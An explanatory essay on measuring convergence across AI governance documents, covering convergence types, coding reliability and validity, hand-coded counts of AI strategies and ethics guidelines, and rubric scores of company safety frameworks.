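# Measuring convergence and divergence across AI governance documents with validated text methods

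## What policy convergence means and how a measure of text is validated

Governments, companies and standards bodies publish documents on how they intend to develop, use and control artificial intelligence. Canada issued what is widely regarded as the first national AI strategy in 2017. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) count 95 countries that had one by the end of 2025. Legislatures have passed AI laws, standards bodies have issued technical standards, and the larger AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and managing severe risks from their models. Political scientists speak of policy convergence when the policies of different jurisdictions or organisations become more alike over time. In AI governance, researchers look for convergence mostly by comparing documents.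 They read and code them by hand, count their words, or compare them with software.

Studies comparing AI governance documents have so far disagreed about what the documents show. *Navigating AI Policy Landscapes* (2025) finds that the United States, Europe, China and Singapore all stress fairness, accountability and transparency, and that all four have adopted or are moving towards rules graded by risk. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) compares the EU, the US, the UK and China and emphasises their differing priorities, such as civil liberties in the EU and US and social stability in China. It considers full harmonisation of AI standards unlikely in the near future. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, go further and argue that the EU, the US and China use the same terms to mean different things. The three works appeared within a year and cover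 the same three powers, so much of their legal material must overlap.

A fourth work, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), falls in between. It finds that eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in all four of the governance areas it maps, and fifteen have them in at least three. But the jurisdictions are alike in their form of governance and their institutions, and hardly at all in binding duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Where such duties exist, they differ in legal form, in what triggers them and in who bears them.

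Some of this disagreement is really about the world, but much of it comes from loose use of "convergence" and from researchers measuring different things in the same texts.

### Convergence as movement

Bennett (1991), in the often-cited review article *What Is Policy Convergence and What Causes It?*, quotes the economist Clark Kerr's definition of convergence as the tendency of societies "to grow more alike". The word "grow" makes convergence a change over time, so two countries with very different AI laws may be converging fast, while two whose laws were identical from the start are similar but not convergent. Knill (2005), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, gives a definition that researchers can check, namely an increase in the similarity of one or more characteristics of a policy across a given set of jurisdictions over a given period. A claim of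 convergence therefore needs evidence from at least two dates, and the statement that four regions now share a risk-based approach covers only one. Faveri and Bhasin blur the point slightly when they define convergence as the tendency of policies "to be or become more alike", since "be" also includes similarity without change.

Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, distinguish the degree, direction and scope of convergence. Degree is how much the spread of policies shrinks between two dates. They measure spread by the standard deviation, and a fall in it is called sigma-convergence. Direction is the shift of the average, upwards to stricter rules or downwards to laxer ones. Scope is the number of countries and policies that take part.

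Direction is meaningful only where people can agree which end of the scale is the top. Holzinger and Knill cite media regulation as a case where people cannot agree, because restricting harmful content competes with freedom of information. Rules on AI-generated content raise the same difficulty. Scope and degree can also conflict. If many countries converge on a point far from the rest, the overall spread may still grow.

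Knill lists three further types. Beta-convergence occurs when laggards catch up by changing faster than leaders. Gamma-convergence is a change in the countries' ranking. Delta-convergence is a fall in the distance between countries' policies and some model policy.

An invented example shows how the types come apart. Suppose an expert scores the strictness of AI rules in four countries from 0 to 10, and a model policy would score 8. The standard deviation of $n$ scores $x_i$ with mean $\bar{x}$ is

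$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

At the first date, the countries score 2, 4, 6 and 8, with a mean of 5. The squared deviations from the mean are 9, 1, 1 and 9. Their average is 5, so the standard deviation is the square root of 5, or 2.24. The table compares this starting point with three possible later states.

| | A | B | C | D | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean distance to the model |
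|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First date | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 2.24 | 3 |
| Laggards catch up | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6.5 | 1.12 | 1.5 |
| All rise by two points | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 2.24 | 2 |
| A leaps, the rest stand still | 10 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 2.24 | 2 |

When the laggards catch up, nearly every test shows convergence. The spread and the distance to the model both halve, the average rises, and three out of four countries move, with the lowest scorer moving furthest. The ranking does not change, so a researcher who tested for gamma-convergence would report no change.

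The bottom two rows contain the same four final scores, so no statistic computed from those scores alone can tell them apart. Yet in one case every country tightened its rules by the same amount, and in the other a single country that had lagged behind overtook all the rest. Both changes bring the group closer to the model, but neither reduces the spread. Knill warns that catching up does not guarantee a fall in variance. A study that reports "convergence" is therefore incomplete unless it names the type.

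### Small choices that reverse a finding

Even with sigma-convergence as the measure, the result depends on decisions that seem routine. *Methodological Pitfalls of Convergence Analysis* (Holzinger, 2006) shows how much, using data on 40 environmental policies in 24 countries between 1970 and 2000.

The most dramatic example is how to rate two countries that both lack a policy. If such pairs count as dissimilar, similarity in Holzinger's data rises from 3 per cent of the possible maximum in 1970 to 65 per cent in 2000, which is strong convergence. If they count as similar, it starts at 82 per cent, falls to 67 per cent by 1990 and ends at 74 per cent, a slight divergence over the whole period. Holzinger concedes that the question has no philosophically true answer, but prefers to count these pairs as dissimilar because the countries had in fact been adopting more and more of the same policies.

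Before 2017, almost no country had an AI strategy. If a researcher counts this shared absence as agreement, countries start out almost perfectly similar, and early adopters can only reduce that similarity.

Late adopters also distort averages. Holzinger's example is the permitted level of coliform bacteria in bathing water. In 1970 only Finland and Sweden had a limit, and the mean was 1,000 per 100 millilitres. By 2000 seventeen countries had one, eleven of them at 10,000, and the mean had risen to 8,000. That rise looks like a loosening, but only Finland and Sweden had relaxed their rules. Similarly, if a dozen countries each pass a first, moderate AI law, the average strictness of AI laws will fall even though there are a dozen more sets of rules. A single outlier can also distort the spread. Limits on zinc discharges seemed to diverge in the 1990s because of Mexico, while those in the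 middle half of the countries converged.

These measures don't identify the causes of convergence. Holzinger and Knill list five: a stronger party imposes a policy, states bind themselves to common rules under international law, states adjust to one another as they compete for business, they learn from or copy one another, or they reach the same answer separately because they face the same problem. Policy diffusion, the spread of a policy from one government to others, is thus a process that may or may not make policies similar, and policies can also become similar without it. For example, two strategies may both promise more doctoral places in machine learning without drawing on a common source.

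### Wording, commitments and practice

Anyone who compares governance documents also has to decide what kind of convergence to measure. Convergence can occur in vocabulary and phrasing, in stated commitments (what the issuer promises to do or requires of others), or in practice (what ministries, regulators and companies go on to do). Holzinger and Knill analyse only the policies that governments adopt, and they write, "The adoption of a programme is a poor predictor of its implementation."

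Governments' AI policies can converge in wording, commitments or practice without converging in the other two. The EU's AI Act attaches legal duties to the label "high-risk", including a conformity assessment before a system goes on the market. Another government can use the same label in a strategy without attaching any duties to it, so that the two documents share wording but not commitments. Even if both governments adopted the same duties, they could enforce them differently.

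Guo and Zhang claim that AI policies use similar words for different content. Holzinger, Jörgens and Knill recount the opposite pattern in *State of the art*, where early comparative studies of environmental policy summed up their results as "different styles, similar content". Those studies found that industrial countries regulated in very different ways but identified much the same risks and had similar success in reducing pollution. A researcher who looks only at wording cannot tell which pattern holds.

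Seen this way, the AI studies disagree less, and both can be right. *Navigating AI Policy Landscapes* finds similarity in principles and in the general shape of regulation. The mapping of twenty middle powers also finds similarity in form, but not in binding duties.

The purpose of a document limits what a researcher can infer from it. Governments write national strategies to announce priorities, attract investment and tell their ministries where to focus, and few of the sentences bind anyone. Companies write safety frameworks to state which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what safeguards they will apply if they find them, and they can usually revise these frameworks themselves. Legislatures write laws to create duties and penalties that courts can apply. Standards bodies write standards to describe a procedure or property precisely enough for an auditor to check it, and adherence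 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

Strategies are not meant to enforce rules, so the lack of an enforcement clause does not make one lax. Mixing document types can create a false trend. If a corpus (the set of documents a study analyses) contains only strategies for 2019 but half strategies and half laws for 2025, the language of obligation will increase even if no country has changed its position. Selecting documents too narrowly can also leave out relevant material. Faveri and Bhasin include only documents that are strictly about AI and cover a whole country. This rule is clear, but it excludes defence strategies, which they suggest may be why national security appears so rarely in their results.

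### From a text to a table of counts

Most automatic methods begin by discarding information, because text can take too many forms for any statistical method to handle directly. A message of thirty words drawn from a vocabulary of a thousand, for example, can take $1{,}000^{30}$ forms. *Text as Data*, a survey by the economists Gentzkow, Kelly and Taddy, describes the usual procedure. The researcher first turns the raw text into an array of numbers, usually counts of words or phrases, and may drop punctuation, numbers, proper names, and very common or very rare words in the process. The researcher then uses the array to predict an unknown quantity, such as how strict a document is, and uses that prediction in further analysis.

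Take three invented provisions. Draft 1 reads "Providers must assess high-risk systems". Draft 2 reads "Providers may assess high-risk systems". Draft 3 reads "Developers must test dangerous models". As a table of counts they look like this:

| | providers | developers | must | may | assess | test | high-risk | dangerous | systems | models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
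| Draft 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Draft 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Drafts 1 and 2 share four words out of five, but a lawyer would call their legal effects opposite, since one imposes a duty and the other grants a permission. Drafts 1 and 3 share only "must" but impose nearly the same duty. Filtering out common words makes this mismatch worse if the list includes "must" and "may", as some lists do, because drafts 1 and 2 then become identical and drafts 1 and 3 have no words in common. The table is an accurate record of wording but is misleading when read as a record of commitments.

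### Reliability

A measure is reliable if repeated or independent measurement of the same text gives the same result. For human coders the usual test is to have two people apply the same codebook (the written rules for what counts as an instance of each category) to the same texts without consulting each other. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who tick boxes at random will sometimes tick the same box. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

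$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of texts on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders read 100 passages and mark those that contain a binding duty. Both say yes to 20 and no to 60. They disagree on the other 20, where each coder alone says yes to ten. Observed agreement is therefore 0.80. Each coder said yes 30 per cent of the time, so chance agreement is $0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.58$, and kappa is $0.22 / 0.42$, or about 0.52, well below the observed agreement.

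The correction for chance matters most for themes that almost every document contains, and AI strategies have several. If two coders each find a commitment to ethical AI in 95 of 100 strategies, and their five exceptions don't overlap, they agree on 90% of the strategies. Chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. Both coders may be competent, but the strategies vary too little to tell from this exercise. A study that reports only percentage agreement on such a theme therefore provides very little evidence about its codebook.

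Unreliable coding can also make countries appear to converge when they have not. If coding errors are random and independent of the true scores, the observed variance is on average the true variance plus the error variance. The four countries in the example could have had a true standard deviation of 1.12, a variance of 1.25, at both dates. If the coding of the early documents had an error variance of 3.75 and the later coding had none, the observed standard deviation would be expected to fall from about 2.24 to 1.12. This would account for all of the convergence in the example without any country changing its policy. Errors of that size, nearly two points on a ten-point scale, are large but not absurd for vague early strategies. A convergence study should therefore report reliability separately for early and late documents.

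Word-counting software is perfectly reliable in the narrow sense that it returns the same count every time. Commercial language models may not return the same result each time. *ValiTex* (Birkenmaier, Lechner and Wagner, 2023), a framework for validating measures drawn from text, excludes closed services such as ChatGPT because the provider can change the model without anyone noticing.

### Validity

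A measure is valid if it captures the intended concept. Reliability does not guarantee validity, because two coders can agree perfectly while measuring the wrong concept. One simple index of strictness is the share of a document's words that express obligation, such as "must", "shall" and "prohibited". There are four common ways to test whether this index is valid.

A measure has face validity if its results look right to someone who knows the documents. This index would probably fail that test at once. Standards bodies conventionally phrase each requirement with "shall", so a voluntary technical standard could easily outrank the AI Act.

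A measure has content validity if it covers all the parts of the concept. Strictness depends on who the rules cover, the exemptions, the penalties and who enforces the rules. A count of obligation words misses most of this, so a law that uses "must" on every page could score as strict even if it exempts nearly everyone.

A researcher can also check the index against other measures of the same thing, such as rankings by lawyers who have not seen the scores. Agreement between them is usually called convergent validity, which is unrelated to policy convergence. This agreement is weak evidence if both measures share a fault, for example if the lawyers also skimmed for "shall".

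A measure has predictive validity if it forecasts facts outside the text, such as inspections, fines or companies withdrawing products. For AI governance, this is the hardest test to pass and probably the most informative, because it is the one that compares the measure with what happens in practice. The results still need careful interpretation, since a strict law may lead to few fines because firms obey it.

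Birkenmaier and colleagues sort the evidence slightly differently. They ask for substantive evidence (the theory behind the measure and the reasons for each design decision), structural evidence (the properties of the model and its output) and external evidence (how the measure relates to independent information). Their checklist includes agreement between human coders in a pilot study only as an optional step under substantive evidence, though many content analyses offer no other check. They developed the checklist because validation practice is unsystematic. An earlier review led by Birkenmaier found that published papers stated what type of evidence a validation step was meant to supply for only 9 per cent of the steps they reported.

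The standard reference for political scientists who use automatic methods is *Text as Data* (Grimmer and Stewart 2013), which shares its title with the economists' survey. It sets out four principles. First, all quantitative models of language are wrong, but some are useful. The table of counts above ignores word order, which readers rely on, yet it may still sort a thousand documents by subject quite well. Second, quantitative methods amplify human effort but do not replace it, so someone still has to read the documents. Third, no single method is best for every task. A technique that finds copied passages may be useless for judging strictness. The fourth principle is to validate, which the article states three times in a row.

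Grimmer and Stewart require validation that is "extensive and problem-specific". The second requirement is the harder one to meet. It is needed because, as Birkenmaier and colleagues explain, no theory of language guarantees that these methods work. The case for using them is that they have worked on similar problems or that nothing else can handle the volume of text. Success on party manifestos or newspaper articles is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on AI laws, and success on AI laws is weak evidence that it will work on company safety frameworks, where the same words are used differently. A claim of convergence also requires a measure that works across the whole period studied. Drafters in 2018 had little reason to write about generative models, and a measure tuned to the vocabulary of 2025 may miss an older way of expressing the same concern. So researchers have to check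 the measure against human reading at both ends of the period, since one that works only on recent documents can make the early ones look more different from one another, or more alike, than they were.

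## Counting themes by hand in national AI strategies and ethics guidelines

Checking a measure against human reading helps only if the human reading is reliable. Many comparisons of AI strategies and ethics guidelines also rely entirely on human reading. Someone reads each document, records its themes and adds up the results.

### How hand coding works

The researcher first drafts a codebook, from theory or from a first reading of the documents, and decides what coders will label: whole documents, paragraphs, sentences or parts of sentences. Coders then practise on texts for which the researcher has prepared an answer key. Where their answers differ from the key, they return to the codebook to find out why, and sometimes the codebook itself needs rewriting. Once practice goes well, at least two people code the same documents independently. The researcher measures how much they agree and settles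 the remaining disagreements before counting the themes.

Benoit (2011), in *Day 3*, a set of lecture slides on content analysis, ranks tests of agreement by strength. The weakest has one coder repeat the same work, which reveals only that person's inconsistency. A stronger test compares two coders. The strongest compares coders with a version that everyone accepts as correct, since two coders can make the same mistake. Conry-Murray and colleagues (2024), who wrote coding guidelines for psychologists, found in simulations that kappa, the agreement statistic that corrects for chance, becomes inflated when researchers test it repeatedly or adjust their categories along the way, so a high kappa on the fifth attempt is weaker evidence of agreement than the same kappa on the first.

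A researcher can count either the documents that contain a theme or the mentions of it. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du 2025), a dissertation comparing the EU, the US, China and the engineering association IEEE, counts mentions. In the Chinese documents, for example, binding legislation makes up 37.9 per cent of the mentions of regulatory approaches. Shares like this have to add up to 100 per cent, so if a government keeps every legal duty and adds a chapter on voluntary standards, its share for legislation falls. Counting documents avoids this problem but treats a passing remark and a whole chapter as equal.

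### How trained coders did when tested

Some of the best evidence on trained coders comes from the Manifesto Project, which has collected party election programmes since 1979 to work out where parties stand. According to Volkens (2002), in *Manifesto Coding Instructions*, the project's members at first coded their own material and held long group discussions to keep their judgments consistent. From 1989 the project hired coders, who worked from a handbook and trained on a test printed in it. Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2015), in *Crowd-Sourced Text Analysis*, report that the project has covered nearly 4,000 manifestos from more than 50 countries. A single expert assigns each sentence in a manifesto to one of 56 categories.

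Coders have to make finer judgments than that description suggests. One sentence in a New Zealand practice text describes unemployment as a waste of productive effort and expresses support for full employment and the dignity of labour. The official answer splits it into three units and codes them as productivity, economic goals and support for labour groups. Coders who took the project's test disagreed on how many units the whole text contained, and their totals had a standard deviation of 19.

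Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011), in *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, gave trained coders sample manifestos and compared their answers with one another and with the project's official coding. The test text was already divided into units, which made the task easier than usual. They call misclassification "a serious and systemic problem" and recommend a much simpler scheme. The project's left-right index is the percentage of right-wing units minus the percentage of left-wing units, so it runs from −100 to 100. In one set of results that Benoit presents, the official score was 25.2 and the test coders' median score was 5.96.

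A gap like that is more than random scatter around the official figure, and its direction makes sense. When coders mislabel sentences more or less at random, they count some right-wing sentences as left-wing and some left-wing ones as right-wing, and the score drifts towards the middle. Careless coding of sentences can therefore make parties look more alike than they are. (Random errors in the scores of whole documents have the opposite effect and increase the spread.)

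McDonald and Budge, in *Getting it (approximately) right (and center and left!)*, defend the project's data, which they say have proved robust and valid in many applications. They think one of the two existing assessments of random error strongly overstates the data's reliability and the other understates it. The critics and defenders could both be largely right, because random mistakes in individual manifestos matter little when a study averages over hundreds of them but a great deal when it compares only a few. Studies of AI strategies are closer to the second case, since most countries have only one or two strategies.

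Benoit and colleagues attribute much of the unreliability to the complexity of the 56-category scheme and the uncertain boundaries between its categories. They instead ask readers to decide whether a sentence is about economic policy, social policy or neither, and then to place it on a five-point scale. Large numbers of untrained online workers answering these simpler questions produced results comparable to those of experts. Because the scheme covers only two policy areas, a researcher who wants to know about forty themes in an AI strategy can't use it.

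### Ethics guidelines up to 2019

The best-known hand count in AI governance, now mainly of historical interest, is "Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines" (2019). Jobin, Ienca and Vayena wanted to know whether the many new guidelines on ethical AI were converging. They searched collections of links, ran keyword searches on Google and followed references until April 2019, and found 84 documents in five languages. Companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The US and the UK together accounted for 34, while Africa and South America were represented only through international bodies.

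One researcher tagged every relevant passage, which produced 3,457 codes, 1,180 of them about ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted these into eleven principles. They describe checking consistency by moving back and forth between the ethical literature and the documents, but they give no agreement statistic. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The researchers saw a global convergence emerging on these five principles. The least common were sustainability, in 14 documents, dignity, in 13, and solidarity, in 6.

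The ranking partly reflects how broad the categories are. The justice and fairness category includes more than a dozen terms, such as bias, diversity, accessibility and the possibility of challenging a decision, while the dignity category contains only the word "dignity". A guideline could therefore count towards justice in many more ways than towards dignity, so part of the gap between 68 and 13 may come from the codebook.

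Jobin and colleagues qualified their totals by reporting that the guidelines differed in how they interpreted the principles, why they considered them important, whom or what they applied them to, and how they proposed to carry them out. Guidelines that called for transparency differed on what developers should disclose, from source code to the limitations of a system to investments in AI. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mostly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Various guidelines assigned responsibility to developers, designers, institutions or industry, and they differed on whether an AI system could itself be accountable in a human-like way. All these positions receive the same code if coders record only whether a guideline mentions responsibility.

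The study also measured the guidelines at a single point in time. Because 88 per cent of them had appeared after 2016, there was hardly an earlier period to compare them with, so "emerging convergence" was an interpretation of what the documents had in common.

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review from the same year, covered fewer guidelines and got a broadly similar list. It counts privacy and fairness in 17 guidelines each, transparency in 15 and the certification of AI products in 4. *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (2021) draws on the version of this review published in 2020 and notes that accountability, privacy and fairness appear in 80 per cent of the guidelines, and that again no principle appears in all of them. The privacy figures of about 80 per cent in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* and 56 per cent in Jobin and colleagues' review are hard to reconcile, because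 the guidelines come from roughly the same years. Selection or coding could explain the difference, but the totals don't show which. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) compares five such reviews. Its account of Jobin and colleagues' study includes both the shared principles and the disagreement over what they mean.

### National strategies up to 2025

Faveri and Bhasin count themes by hand in government AI strategies and track them over time. They kept 74 national strategies from their worldwide search that were accessible and in English, and added the regional strategies of the African Union, the EU and the Nordic-Baltic countries. They read all of these to identify themes, built a codebook, and then read each strategy again to apply it. The codes fall under goals (what the strategy is meant to achieve), approaches (how to achieve it) and principles (the values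 to respect in doing so). For every code they found, they copied the supporting passage into a spreadsheet. They then converted the results into ones and zeros and added them up by year of publication.

Support for national AI research, coded as an approach, is the most common code and appears in 71 of the 74 strategies. Ethical use of AI, coded as a principle, appears in 68. Building national capacity is a goal in 61 strategies and becoming an AI leader is a goal in 59, but only 23 include human rights among their goals and 15 include national security. Fewer than 30 include plans to encourage public consultation or focus on legislation, and fewer than 35 include human dignity or diversity and inclusion among their principles. Faveri and Bhasin conclude that governments are converging strongly on economic competitiveness, research and ethical use, but still diverge on human rights, public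 participation and human-centred values. They warn of ethics washing, where a government adopts the language of ethics without matching commitments.

They also compare national strategies with regional ones, and find the closest match in the African Union, where only two national goals are missing from the continental strategy. In the EU, the Commission and the member states agree on economic goals and regulation, but the Commission gives more weight to diversity and inclusion, while member states more often mention human rights and national security as goals. The Nordic-Baltic countries share broad ethical values with their regional strategy but few operational plans.

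This test favours broad regional strategies. A long regional document that touches on nearly every theme will contain a match for almost anything a member writes, while a short declaration of values will not, whether or not any government has read either. The dates are also a problem. Faveri and Bhasin say that Ireland's 2024 strategy mirrors the Commission's ambition for global leadership, but the EU regional strategy they identify is a plan from 2025. Ireland may have followed earlier Commission documents, or the influence may have run the other way.

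Faveri and Bhasin report no agreement statistic for their codes, in the paper or its appendices, and do not say how many people did the coding. The codebook in the appendix has 84 codes (22 broad and 62 specific), compared with the 56 categories that the manifesto coders had so much trouble with. It lists labels without rules for borderline cases, and several labels overlap. International cooperation, for example, appears three times, under goals, approaches and principles. Faveri and Bhasin cite the mention of AI training grants in Spain's 2024 strategy as evidence for a code about highly skilled workers and graduate students, but it would fit at least as well under either of two other codes, "Fund AI Related Education" and "Invest in AI Higher Ed".

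The 23 strategies are those coded for human rights as a goal, which the codebook places under becoming an AI leader. A separate code under ethical use covers strategies that uphold human rights as a principle. A government that promises to respect human rights in all uses of AI could therefore be missing from the 23, so the number is weak evidence that most governments neglect the subject.

Saving the passage behind every code is good practice because it lets another reader check the coder's decision. But an overlooked theme is recorded as a zero with no passage, so checking the zeros means reading the whole strategy again. False positives can also badly distort the count for a rare theme. If only 12 of 74 strategies had national security as a goal and the coder wrongly ticked 5 per cent of the other 62, the total would be about 15, and a fifth of those would be mistakes.

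### The arithmetic of yes/no codes

Even with perfect coding, it is not obvious that a common theme indicates convergence and a rare one divergence. Two strategies are alike on a theme if both include it or both leave it out. If a share $p$ of strategies includes the theme, the chance that two strategies drawn at random match is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

The table applies this to the published totals. The percentages follow from Faveri and Bhasin's counts but are not in their paper. The last column leaves out pairs in which neither strategy has the theme, and gives the chance that both include it if at least one does, which is $p/(2-p)$. (The formulas allow the same strategy to be drawn twice, which changes the results by no more than about a point.)

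| Theme | Strategies out of 74 | Faveri and Bhasin's reading | Two strategies match | Both include it, if either does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support research | 71 | Convergence | 92% | 92% |
| Ethical use | 68 | Convergence | 85% | 85% |
| Build capacity | 61 | Convergence | 71% | 70% |
| Become an AI leader | 59 | Convergence | 68% | 66% |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 | Divergence | 57% | 18% |
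| National security | 15 | Divergence | 68% | 11% |

Becoming an AI leader and national security have the same match rate, because 59 strategies include the first and 59 leave out the second, yet the paper treats the first as strong convergence and the second as divergence. The same problem appears in Jobin and colleagues' study of ethics guidelines. Two guidelines match 87 per cent of the time on solidarity, which hardly any mention, and 77 per cent of the time on transparency, but only 51 per cent of the time on privacy, which is one of the five principles said to be converging.

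Holzinger faced the question of whether shared silence should count as similarity with environmental policies, and the answer changes the order here too. Strategies are more alike on national security than on human rights if silence counts, and less alike if it does not. One reason to be wary of counting it is that two governments may leave national security to their defence strategies, in which case the silence of their AI strategies is little evidence of whether they agree. A researcher who leaves shared silence out should say so, and "few governments mention this" describes the result more accurately than "governments diverge on this". The themes that divide the strategies are those that close to half of them include, which may be true of human dignity and of diversity and inclusion.

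The same arithmetic also complicates comparisons over time. The standard deviation of a yes/no code is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest when exactly half the strategies include the theme. If a policy spreads from 10 per cent of countries to 50 and then to 90, the standard deviation rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and returns to 0.3, while the match rate falls from 82 per cent to 50 and returns to 82. A test for sigma-convergence at the halfway point would show divergence, even though every change so far had been a country adopting the same policy. Holzinger's figures dipped and partly recovered in this way when she counted shared absence as similarity. The overall total for human rights, 31 per cent, is consistent with either an early point on such a path or a theme that never catches on.

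The match formula also shows that two coders guessing at random, each applying a code at its published rate, would agree on about 85 per cent of strategies for ethical use and 57 per cent for human rights. If real coders agreed on 90 per cent of strategies for each code, kappa would be about 0.33 for ethical use and 0.77 for human rights. A single agreement figure averaged over all 84 codes would hide this difference. Readers need kappa for each code, or at least for the codes on which the conclusions rest.

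### Different countries every year

Faveri and Bhasin's evidence for change consists of the yearly totals, which have several problems. One is a discrepancy of a single document, which is too small to change anything important. A figure legend lists 3, 5, 18, 9, 11, 5, 6, 12 and 6 strategies for 2017 to 2025, which adds up to 75. The limitations section gives 5 for 2025, which produces the correct total of 74.

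The uneven number of strategies per year matters more. With 18 published in 2019 and 5 in 2022, almost any common theme will have a higher total in 2019. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge that this can mislead. They decided against percentages because some years have so few strategies that a single document would change the result a lot (in 2017 the only possible values are 0, 33, 67 and 100 per cent). They could instead have pooled the years into two periods, with 35 strategies from 2017 to 2020 and 39 from 2021 to 2025.

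These numbers contradict their statement that support for research "has steadily increased". Only three strategies in the dataset lack the code, so at least 15 of the 18 strategies from 2019 must have it. At most 5 from 2022 can have it, so the yearly total fell. The share of strategies with the code had almost no room to rise, and any upward trend would depend on when those three exceptions appeared. They also write that capacity-building and AI leadership were consistently present in all years. This is good evidence that governments had similar aims from the beginning, and therefore evidence against convergence on these goals.

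Pooling the years would still leave the hardest problem, which is that each period contains different countries. Suppose half of the strategies from one group of governments mention human rights, and none from a second group do. Ten strategies appear in an early period, eight of them from the first group, and four mention human rights. Ten more appear later, only two of them from the first group, and one mentions human rights. The share has dropped from 40 per cent to 10 per cent without any government changing its position. Yearly totals of AI strategies can shift in the same way, because countries that wrote one in 2018 are unlikely to be a random sample of those that wrote one in 2024. Faveri and Bhasin's finding that explainability and reliability appear more often after 2020 is more interesting than the trend in research support, since neither theme was universal at the start, but it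 could also reflect a change in which countries were publishing.

A researcher can remove the effect by following the same countries over time. For example, one group could contain every country that had a strategy by the end of 2020, with each strategy counted until the government replaces it, and a separate group could contain countries that publish their first strategy later. Any change in the first group then comes from governments that rewrote their strategies. Faveri and Bhasin's dataset allows some of this comparison because it includes updated strategies as extra documents. Their appendix lists 83 countries with accessible strategies and marks 20 of these as not in English, which would leave 63 countries and eleven updates among the 74 documents. But the paper's text reports only eleven exclusions, which would leave 72 countries and two updates at most. If the appendix is right, up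 to eleven countries have an earlier and a later strategy to compare, and those pairs are the only direct evidence in the dataset of governments changing their policies.

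## Scoring AI companies' safety frameworks against a rubric

Yes/no coding can miss that a company has weakened a commitment. In February 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, promised in its safety framework that outside testers would try to break its safeguards. In the August version it wrote only that it "may" show vetted testers unredacted copies of its publications. A coder recording whether the framework mentions external testers could mark "yes" for both versions. With a rubric, the coder scores how firm and specific each commitment is, so the August version gets a lower score.

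*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven broad criteria, such as robustness and transparency, with grades from A to F, but does not grade any company. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) breaks such qualities into 65 narrower criteria and applies them to the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one.

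### What the 780 scores show

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria, for a total of 780 scores. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A company gets 0 if it does not mention the subject, 50 if it covers the subject adequately but with important gaps, and 100 only for an exemplary commitment. The researchers read only the frameworks, because including research papers and model documentation would have favoured large companies, which publish far more of both than small ones.

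The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable and what should trigger action, reducing risks, and governance. Within each dimension the weights multiply. For example, a policy of halting development when safeguards fall short counts for 20 per cent of its group of criteria, and that group counts for 65 per cent of its dimension, so the policy counts for $0.20 \times 0.65 \times 0.25$, or 3.25 per cent, of the total. Meta scored 75 per cent on this criterion in the first version of the study, so it could delete its promise to stop development and lose only about 2.4 points overall.

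Total scores run from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. Stelling and colleagues also combined the highest mark any company achieved on each criterion into a "peer ceiling" of 54 per cent. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top mark went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 per cent for its management committee on AI risk, while most companies scored 0. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90 per cent for board oversight.

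If all twelve frameworks had the same content, they would all get the same score on each criterion, and the ceiling would equal the median. The 36-point gap is therefore evidence of divergence. It probably overstates the divergence, though, because the ceiling combines the highest score on each criterion. Adding a company can raise the ceiling but never lower it, and scoring errors also push it up.

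Suppose that all twelve frameworks deserve exactly 25 per cent on every criterion, but a scorer mistakenly gives 50 one time in ten and 10 one time in ten. The average total is then 26 per cent. The chance that at least one of the twelve gets a 50 on a given criterion is $1 - 0.9^{12}$, or 72 per cent, so the ceiling is about 43 per cent, 17 points above the average, even though the frameworks all deserve the same score. The real gap is about twice as large, so errors of this size could explain some of it but not all.

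Similar totals can also hide divergence. In the study's first version, which contains the full table of scores, Meta scored 22 per cent overall and Google DeepMind 20. Their marks differed on 39 of the 65 criteria, and the average difference across all 65 was 15 points. For its policy on halting development, Meta scored 75 per cent and Google DeepMind 10. Both companies scored zero on 14 of the 26 criteria where their marks matched, which again raises Holzinger's question of whether omitting the same things counts as similarity.

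### What a second set of scores would add

One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more reviewed the scores, and the team discussed disagreements until few remained. The team published a rationale for every score, including zeros, whereas Faveri and Bhasin did not explain the zeros in their spreadsheet.

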